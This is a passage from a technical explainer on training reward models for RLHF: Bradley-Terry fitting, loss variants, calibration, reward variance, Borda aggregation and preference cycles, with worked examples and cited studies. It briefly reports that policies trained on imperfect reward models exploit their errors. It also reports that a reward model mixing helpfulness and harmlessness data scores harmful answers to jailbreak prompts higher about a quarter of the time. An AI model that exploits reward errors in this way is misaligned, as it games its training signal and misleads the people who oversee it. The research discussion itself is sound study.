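Sports statisticians have the same problem with new teams, and solve it by predicting a team's strength from features such as its line-up or budget. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry model becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two sets of features. A reward model does this with features learned by a language model. Every comparison helps to estimate the same function of the text.

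Sun and colleagues prove that this works in principle. Their theorem covers a neural network that takes a fixed list of $d$ features and learns from $n$ comparisons. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error in its predicted preference probabilities shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the true reward function is, and $\alpha$ is larger when near-certain outcomes are rarer. As the error shrinks, the gaps between fitted scores approach the true gaps.

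The guarantee is weak for realistic values of $d$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $d = 4$ features, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, so ten times as much data cuts the bound by about two thirds. Language models represent text with thousands of features, and with $d = 2{,}048$ the same increase in data cuts the bound by less than 1%. Reward models clearly learn faster than that, presumably because preferences depend on far fewer features, but the theorem doesn't show this. The theorem also assumes that a true reward exists and that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels.

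A small error in a predicted probability $p$ produces an error in the score gap about $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large. An error of half a percentage point shifts the gap by 0.02 when $p$ is 50%, but by about 0.5 when $p$ is 99%. Lopsided pairs therefore give a poor estimate of the gap's size, much less precise than the estimate from close pairs.

### Order consistency and an ordinary classifier

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. They propose aiming for order consistency instead, which means that the truly better of any two responses gets the higher score. Any increasing function of the true reward satisfies this. For the wedding notes, scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would do as well as 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −0.5.

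That is right for a system that generates many responses and returns the highest-scoring one. It isn't enough for PPO or GRPO, because the policy gradient depends on the gaps between scores. Changing the scores to 4, 3, 2 and 1 would double A's lead over B and nearly halve C's lead over D.

Noisy labels are also a problem. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with the labelers will also mostly agree with the true order, but the proof assumes that labelers are right more than 90% of the time on most pairs. In OpenAI's summarisation project, labelers were probably right closer to 83% of the time.

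If only the order of the responses matters, an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model. Developers split each pair into two examples, one labeled "won" and one labeled "lost", and train the classifier to tell winners from losers. The classifier estimates roughly how often a response would beat a random opponent, and the log-odds of that estimate are the response's score. Because the classifier doesn't need to process pairs, developers can use standard tools such as gradient-boosted decision trees.

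Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models of two to eight billion parameters and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with errors added. Each new reward model then picked the response it rated best out of 500, and the existing model judged the picks. The classifiers generally did better, and their lead grew as more of the labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

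Human labels are probably noisier than that, which would favour the classifier. But the reward models in these runs were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed features, and none of the runs used reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that the gaps between a classifier's scores would be better for PPO or GRPO.

The same experiments give reason to compare responses to different prompts, not only responses to the same prompt. Two random responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, which makes them hard to label correctly. In Sun and colleagues' simple model, labelers get 67% of pairs right when the responses' true scores vary about as much as the labelers' noise, and 84% when the variance of the scores is ten times larger. Comparing responses to different prompts increases the typical difference in quality and led to better reward models, especially where responses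 to the same prompt were alike. However, the simulated labeler could score any response to any prompt, while people would find such comparisons much harder.

### Losses that use more of the label

The standard loss uses only the identity of the winner. Several variants also use the strength of the preference, or accept ties:

| Variant | Loss for one pair with gap Δ | Best gap for that pair alone |
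|---|---|---|
| Standard | −log σ(Δ) | no finite value |
| Margin m | −log σ(Δ − m) | no finite value |
| Weight w | −w log σ(Δ) | no finite value |
| Soft label p | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| Tie | soft label with p = 0.5 | 0 |

Meta used a margin for its Llama 2 reward models. One version set $m$ to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". For a pair with a reward gap of 0.5, a margin of 3 raises the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the gap from 0.38 to 0.92, so strong preferences produce larger gaps. Wang and colleagues instead used weighting, which multiplies the gradient by a constant.

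In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that margins and weights aren't derived from a model of the labeler. The data don't determine whether "significantly better" should mean a margin of 3 or 5, so developers have to guess or tune the number, and tune it again if the answer options change.

Soft labels are easier to interpret, as the share of people who would prefer the response. They also avoid infinite reward gaps. For a soft label of 0.75, the gap that minimizes the loss is 1.10, the same as for three wins in four. Liu, Pan and colleagues justify this loss in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), assuming only that the numbers assigned to the labels are right on average, so if 80% of people prefer A, the labels for A average 0.8. To make this more likely, they suggest telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer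 that response. They prove that, under this assumption, finer labels make a model less prone to fit noise.

To test this, Liu and colleagues had a large reward model generate preference labels with different numbers of levels, then trained two small models on them. Using five levels instead of two raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.0% for a Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a Gemma model. Most of that gain came from adding a third level for ties. On pairs similar to the training pairs, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

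These labels were constructed to be right on average, but human labels may not be, because "much better" may describe how large the difference is rather than how many people would agree.

Ties are useful because they pull the gap between two responses' scores towards zero, which counteracts the growth that one-sided labels cause. Liu and colleagues trained models on 32,768 pairs with different shares of ties, and used a loss to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the intended ones. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. The Gemma model trained without ties had a loss of 6.48, even though it ranked 93.6% of similar pairs correctly, so its gaps must have been very large. When half the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.58 and accuracy rose to 95.3%. On RewardBench, ties had no consistent effect on accuracy. Training only on ties failed, as one would expect,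 because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

An older approach, the Rao-Kupper model from 1967, handles ties by predicting them. It sets the probability that A wins to $\sigma(\Delta - \ln\lambda)$ and the probability that B wins to $\sigma(-\Delta - \ln\lambda)$, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. With $\lambda = 2$, if two responses are equally good, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a one-third chance. Liu and colleagues consider this needlessly complicated, since $\lambda$ needs tuning and each extra level of preference would add another parameter to tune.

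Afsharrad and colleagues avoid the tuning by learning these numbers from the labels. Their model divides the range of possible score gaps with thresholds. A gap between two neighbouring thresholds most likely produces a label such as "slightly better", and a gap above the highest threshold most likely produces "significantly better". With a single threshold on each side of zero, this is the Rao-Kupper model. On standard benchmarks, their model matched or beat the accuracy of margins, weights and soft labels, and it predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. It still needs a penalty on large values, because if every training pair already falls between the correct thresholds, scaling up the scores and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss.

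*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single score, using the language model's probabilities for those digits. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. If A gets a 7 or an 8 with equal probability, and B gets a 6 with probability 0.4 and a 7 with probability 0.6, then A wins with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Training maximises the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. The scalar reward is the average rating, here 7.5 for A and 6.6 for B.

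The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. A free distribution can also have two peaks, for a response that some people love and others dislike. And because the ratings have fixed ends, labels about absolute quality can guide them. Annotators marked responses as good, normal or bad, and training concentrated the ratings in 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 to match. The paper compares the methods on role-play responses, using an average of four accuracy measures:

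| Method | Role-play data only | General data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ratings from 1 to 9 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ratings plus quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Using the rating distribution worked better than the plain Bradley-Terry model but barely better than using a margin. Adding quality labels helped more but required extra annotation.

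### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Before using a reward model in PPO or GRPO, developers test it on pairs held out of training and count how often it scores the chosen response higher. They should hold out whole prompts, because a labeler's ranking of several responses to one prompt produces many pairs that share responses. Label noise also limits this accuracy. If labelers pick the better response 83% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match only 83% of their labels.

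Public benchmarks reduce this noise by using responses that can be checked as right or wrong. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and in five of its six categories the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth category covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There the model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, with a larger gap between the two groups than among the correct answers. When the benchmark came out in mid-2025, the best model averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

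Malik and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict usefulness. Across 113 reward models, benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the model picked the best of 16 responses. The relationship was much weaker for PPO. They trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Except for the worst ones, the reward models that suited the policy all gave similar results, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

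Some high-scoring reward models did badly in PPO when they came from a different starting model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Calibration of predicted win probabilities

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged but changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling a gap of 1.10 to 2.20, for example, raises the predicted probability of a win from 75% to 90%. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often responses win, so that responses with a predicted 75% chance of winning win 75% of the time.

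The standard measure is expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes it as grouping pairs with similar predictions and comparing the average prediction in each group with the actual share of wins. Suppose 600 pairs have an average prediction of 65% and a win share of 62%, and another 400 have an average prediction of 90% and a win share of 78%. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the pairs gives an error of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.6 percentage points.

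If the predictions are too extreme throughout, dividing all scores by a constant can correct them. For example, if responses predicted to win 90% of the time win only 75% of the time, the right constant is 2. The division doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty.

An overall calibration figure can hide errors that cancel out. A model might predict 70% for both a set of emails and a set of poems, when the true shares are 60% for the emails and 80% for the poems. If the sets are the same size, the pooled predictions look perfectly calibrated, so calibration is worth checking separately for each type of prompt. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) works out these distinctions for rankings. It also reports that better-calibrated reward models usually, but not always, had higher benchmark accuracy, so neither test can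 replace the other.

Calibration in this sense applies to the difference between two responses' scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single response's score isn't a probability, so a safety filter that needs a probability has to learn a separate conversion.

### Spread of scores within a prompt

A reward model can be accurate and still teach a policy very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how widely the scores vary among responses that the policy is likely to write for one prompt:

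$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The variance of the scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a policy writes the four wedding notes equally often, the variance is 0.91. If it never writes D and writes the other three equally often, the variance is 0.07, although no score has changed.

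Low variance slows training because the policy gradient depends on differences between scores and vanishes as the scores get closer together. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

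They also tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixes of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth kept the true ranking of all responses but squeezed their scores together. They put all the reward models on a common scale, so that differences in variance didn't just reflect different units. Four of the six were:

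| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an equal mix | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from only six reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect.

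Accuracy matters more as training goes on. In longer runs with the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy had started to exploit the models' errors. In a separate experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. The best reward model also depended on the policy. This may help explain Malik and colleagues' poor PPO results with mismatched starting models, although they didn't measure variance.

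A developer can easily check the spread by sampling several responses per prompt from the policy, scoring them, and comparing the typical spread within a prompt with the spread across the whole set. A relatively small within-prompt spread isn't always a fault, because the responses may be equally good, and a large one may be noise. To find out, the developer needs labels on some of those responses. Accuracy on a public dataset is a poor substitute. Of the five models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs and the lowest on pairs of the policy's own responses.

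## What is lost when comparisons become scores

A reward model can predict held-out labels well and still give PPO or GRPO misleading rewards. Part of the problem comes from converting comparisons to scores, and more labels or a bigger network would not fix that part. Some of the information lost in the conversion affects only the sizes of the scores, but some can change which response scores highest.

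### No common zero point

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score gaps, adding any amount $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ leaves it unchanged:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,A) + c(x)] - [r(x,B) + c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big).$$

The four wedding notes have scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −0.5, but 12.0, 11.5, 11.4 and 9.5 would fit the labels equally well. Suppose two explanations of compound interest score 3.0 and 2.2. Both explanations score higher than every note in the first set and lower than every note in the second, and the labels give no reason to prefer either result.

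The constant added to a prompt's rewards doesn't change how whole policies rank. Every policy answers every prompt, so the constant adds the same amount to each policy's average reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically by average reward if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus an amount that may differ from prompt to prompt.

Comparing scores across prompts causes problems. A filter that rejects every response below zero would discard note D under the first set of scores and keep it under the second. A chart of average reward by topic can't show which topics the policy handles badly. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that PPO can also react to the constant, so two reward models with identical preference information may produce different policies. Developers can force the scores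 for each prompt to average zero, but that is only a convention, and the average would be zero even if all four responses were unusable.

### Agreement is not importance

The fitted gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers the first:

| Labelers preferring the winner | Odds | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
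| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

If 99% of labelers object to a spelling mistake but only 75% can spot a wrong diagnosis, the reward gap for the spelling mistake is more than four times as large.

One defence of the Bradley-Terry model is that people make more mistakes on close calls, so their inconsistency carries information about how much better one response is. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reply that this works only if one knows how inconsistency relates to benefit. Suppose people choose each response with probability proportional to its benefit. They then prefer a benefit of 0.9 to one of 0.3 three times in four, and 0.03 to 0.01 equally often. The model fits a score gap of 1.10 to both pairs, although the first difference in benefit is thirty times the second. The choices do follow a Bradley-Terry model, but its scores are logarithms of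 the benefits.

Labelers may also be more consistent on some prompts than on others, which stretches the reward gaps on the more consistent prompts. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem allows the constant to vary by prompt but requires the multiplier to be the same for all prompts.

To measure benefit more directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labelers valued each of more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. One high-value pair (6.34) contained a full answer about data structures and a bare spreadsheet error. A low-value pair (0.13) contained two accurate definitions of "nuclear family".

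They then compared ordinary DPO, which trains on the pairs directly, with a version that also fits the stated amounts. In a small test, each method was used to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts, and labelers said which model they preferred overall. The version with amounts favoured the model labelers preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

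The gains were smaller when they trained a full model with seven billion parameters:

| Measure | DPO | DPO with stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on a public benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Using the amounts barely changed how many pairs the model got right, but it was right more often on pairs people cared about more and less often on pairs that were about style. The labelers didn't actually pay these amounts. Because a sum of money means less to a rich person than to a poor one, the researchers rescaled each labeler's amounts. None of these runs used a reward model with PPO or GRPO, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

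### When annotators want different things

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and the other 40% gain 5 from getting B instead of A. If everyone picks the response they gain more from, A wins 60% of comparisons and scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. But B is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. More labels would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but would not correct the ranking.

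*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their preference labels teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal.

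They also prove that when the Bradley-Terry fit pools such votes, it ranks responses by their Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's total by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives its average win rate against the others.

The reason is visible in the gradient of the loss. Suppose each response has its own score and labelers compare every pair equally often, with a share $p(a,b)$ preferring $a$ to $b$. Each comparison moves a response's score by the difference between the actual and the predicted result. The fit settles where these movements cancel out:

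$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The left side is the predicted number of wins for $a$, and the right side is the actual number. The fit therefore matches every response's average win rate, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores rank responses by average win rate.

This differs from majority rule. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers rank the wedding notes A, B, C, while the other 40 find A too familiar and rank them B, C, A:

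| Pair | Actual share | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so B scores 0.30 higher than A even though most people prefer A to B. That could be a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks B last. But labelers can exploit the rule. If the 60 labelers who prefer A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

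The Borda count in effect replaces each person's benefit from a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking. Telling one person about a grant that pays for college and giving another a slightly neater answer might both raise a response from the 50th percentile to the 90th, and the two improvements would then count equally. However, using percentiles also prevents a few people with extreme tastes from deciding everything, which is sometimes desirable.

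Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order still matches the order of average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because people disagree about it far more than about most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

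*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a trained policy falls short by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the policy's average benefit. In the paper's model, each person's benefits lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A consistency parameter $k$ multiplies the difference in benefit, so with $k = 5$ a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time.

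Suppose 20% of people gain 1 from A and nothing from B, while 80% gain 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The first group picks A 99% of the time, and the second picks A 38% of the time. A wins 50% of comparisons overall, so the fit gives A and B equal scores, even though A's average benefit is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so a benefit ten times as large adds only about four times as much to the probability of winning.

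With many alternatives and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a ratio below

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $k = 5$. Without a limit on how far the policy moves from the reference policy, the worst case for a Bradley-Terry reward model grows at least in proportion to $k$ and at most in proportion to $k^2$. These are worst cases for deliberately awkward populations. They don't show how much benefit a typical dataset loses.

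### One style for many prompts

Similar losses can occur when all labelers agree. A policy can't learn a separate best style for every prompt, so it has to apply general habits to prompts that it doesn't distinguish. Zhao and colleagues treat the prompts as the voters in an election between these habits. The table below puts numbers on their example, in which the policy has to use one of three styles for all three prompts:

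| Style | Benefit on prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total benefit | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

The bold style wins the most comparisons, even though the careful style does the most good overall. The careful style is never the best on any prompt. It comes a close second, but the labels record only which response won, not by how much.

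Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons, some set of benefits makes the ratio of the best achievable benefit to the actual one at least proportional to the square root of the number of styles, $m$. This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited, free of errors and made on fresh responses throughout training. A small number of numerical ratings, proportional to $(\log m)^2$, is enough to keep the ratio below a fixed limit.

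Their practical example is backtracking, where a model stops partway through a problem and corrects itself. Most of the backtracking they examined in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was unnecessary, but a model that can't tell when it has made a mistake may do better by checking often. For each of 50 reasoning and maths questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Each choice is sensible on its own, but a policy trained on such labels would learn to check less often. The judge was an AI model, and the researchers didn't train a policy on its choices, so the experiment supports only the first step of this argument, that the labels favour direct answers.

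### Cycles

A single score per response can't represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Cycles can arise even if every labeler is consistent. Suppose one third of labelers rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds of labelers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Suppose two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each response has an average win rate of 50%, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, and the reward gives PPO and GRPO no basis for favoring any of them. The training loss is 0.69 per comparison, only slightly above the 0.64 that a model predicting the correct two-thirds probabilities would reach, so the problem is easy to miss. Some methods that train on comparisons without a reward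 score can represent such cyclic preferences.

Stochastic transitivity is the usual name for the absence of such cycles when choices are partly random. It comes in three strengths. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half of the time:

- Weak transitivity requires A to beat C at least half of the time.
- Moderate transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the less decisive of the other two results.
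- Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the more decisive one.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies all three forms of transitivity and also determines exactly how often A beats C, because the odds multiply. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 each, so A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If A actually beat C 80% of the time, the preferences would satisfy strong transitivity but would not fit the model.

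*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no cycle. It also shows that under a standard model of random rankings with at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But one cycle among thousands of responses may do little harm, so how often cycles occur matters more than whether any exist.

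To count them, have a judge compare every pair among $n$ responses and let $s_i$ be the number of wins for response $i$. In any three responses without a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. Response $i$ is that winner in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ triples, so the number of cycles is

$$\binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

If four responses have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, two of the four triples are cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that in large sets, at most about a quarter of triples can be cycles. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would also produce cycles in a quarter of triples, so a rate of 20% is close to random.

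Pokharel and colleagues applied this count to small open models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. The share of cycles stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew, whereas a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores predicts a falling share. This is weaker evidence against the Bradley-Terry model than it seems, because the smaller sets were random samples from the larger ones, and random sampling leaves the expected share of cycles unchanged under any model.

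Published rates of intransitivity for AI judges depend heavily on how ties are treated. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, counts a violation if A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. That needn't be a contradiction, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare responses from sets of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on about 4% of prompts when the chatbots differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23% in every case. After averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts and both orders of presentation, they found no cycles among the chatbots.

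In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) separated true cycles from problems with ties. They tested six newer, mostly small judges on two collections of school texts and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the two texts. The rate of true cycles was 0.0% in all twelve combinations of judge and collection. Between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples had two ties and one clear winner.

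The judges compared texts of widely varying quality on a single criterion, which makes cycles less likely. Responses that one policy writes to one prompt are often closer in quality, so cycles may be more common among them. Even so, these results suggest that cycles are a smaller problem than differences in benefit, at least for AI judges that compare each pair in both orders.

Ordinary preference datasets can't show how often people's judgments of chatbot responses form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Counting cycles requires all three comparisons among the same three responses, which separate pairs don't provide. Rankings do provide them, but a single ranking can't contain a cycle, so cycles can appear only when several rankings are pooled.

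### Several qualities in one score

Labelers may differ in their criteria as well as their tastes. Suppose they choose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the safer one in the other half. A harmful answer to a dangerous request beats a refusal in 90% of the helpfulness comparisons and 20% of the safety comparisons. It wins 55% overall, so it scores 0.20 higher than the refusal.

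Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's data, which contains separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained three reward models and gave them pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful:

| Training data | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
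|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data favoured the harmful response a quarter of the time. A model trained only on harmlessness data did so far less often, but it was no better than guessing at identifying the more helpful response. Keeping separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness would let a developer decide how to trade one off against the other.

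If nobody recorded which question each labeler answered, a reward model that gives each response a range of scores can still help, because conflicting labels widen the range. One such model favoured the harmful response 32.1% of the time based on its average score, but only 13.4% based on a score near the bottom of the range. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The experiment measured only the reward models' choices, not how a policy trained on them would behave.

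### The other alternatives

A response's score stays the same whatever it is compared with. This reflects Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. It requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when other options become available. The Bradley-Terry model is the version for two options. With more options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score.

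If note A scores 2.0 and note B scores 1.5, people choose A over B 62% of the time. If a third note differs from B by only one word and also scores 1.5, the axiom predicts that A's share falls to 45%. But people who prefer A have no reason to switch to a near-copy of the note they already rejected. A should keep about 62%, while B and its copy divide the rest.

Reward models usually learn from pairs, so this exact situation doesn't arise in training. The assumption still matters because it implies that the scores don't depend on which pairs developers choose to compare. That is true only if the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels correctly. In the example with 100 labelers, B scored 0.30 higher than A when the data included C, but A scored 0.41 higher than B when the same people's votes were counted without C.

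Gölz and colleagues construct an extreme case of this. Nearly all comparisons involve a popular third response, so the scores fit those comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between A and B. A limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy then makes the popular response almost unreachable, so the choice between A and B depends on their badly fitted scores. The loss in average benefit can grow exponentially with $k$. The construction requires training pairs that differ greatly from the reference policy's responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the two match. Labeling pairs of the policy's own responses should therefore reduce the risk.

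### When a correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a correct order is enough for picking the best of several samples, so the missing zero point and the sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter for that task. But pooling labels from different people or criteria can change the order.

PPO and GRPO use the gaps as well. Wu and colleagues make this explicit by rewriting the policy gradient in terms of pairs. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two independent samples from the policy. Using the policy's expected reward as the baseline and averaging over both orders of the samples gives

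$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\, \nabla \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right].$$

Each pair pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring response, and the score gap determines how hard. With several responses, changing the gaps can even reverse the direction for one of them. Take the wedding notes again, assume that the policy writes all four equally often, and subtract the average score:

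| Note | Fitted score | Minus average | Rank score | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +0.9 | 4 | +1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | +0.4 | 3 | +0.5 |
| C | 1.4 | +0.3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.6 | 1 | −1.5 |

Both sets of scores put the notes in the same order. But training on the fitted scores makes the rambling note C more likely, because D's low score brings the average below C's, while training on the rank scores makes C less likely.

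If the policy trained on this prompt alone, without a KL penalty and for long enough, it would end up writing A in either case. Real training stops much earlier, penalizes moving away from the reference policy, and uses the same weights for every prompt, so the gaps between scores affect how far the policy moves towards A and which other prompts it improves on. Using ranks instead of fitted scores doesn't avoid the problem, because ranking treats every step down the order as equally important.

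## Putting reward scores on a usable scale for PPO

Preference labels don't determine the zero point of each prompt's scores or how large the score gaps are relative to the KL penalty. Only the size of the gaps affects the policy that PPO would eventually reach, but the zero point can still disrupt training because PPO's critic has to learn it.

### The policy that KL-penalised training aims for

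For a single prompt, training tries to maximise the average of $r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ over responses from the policy. To find the best possible policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ turns the objective into

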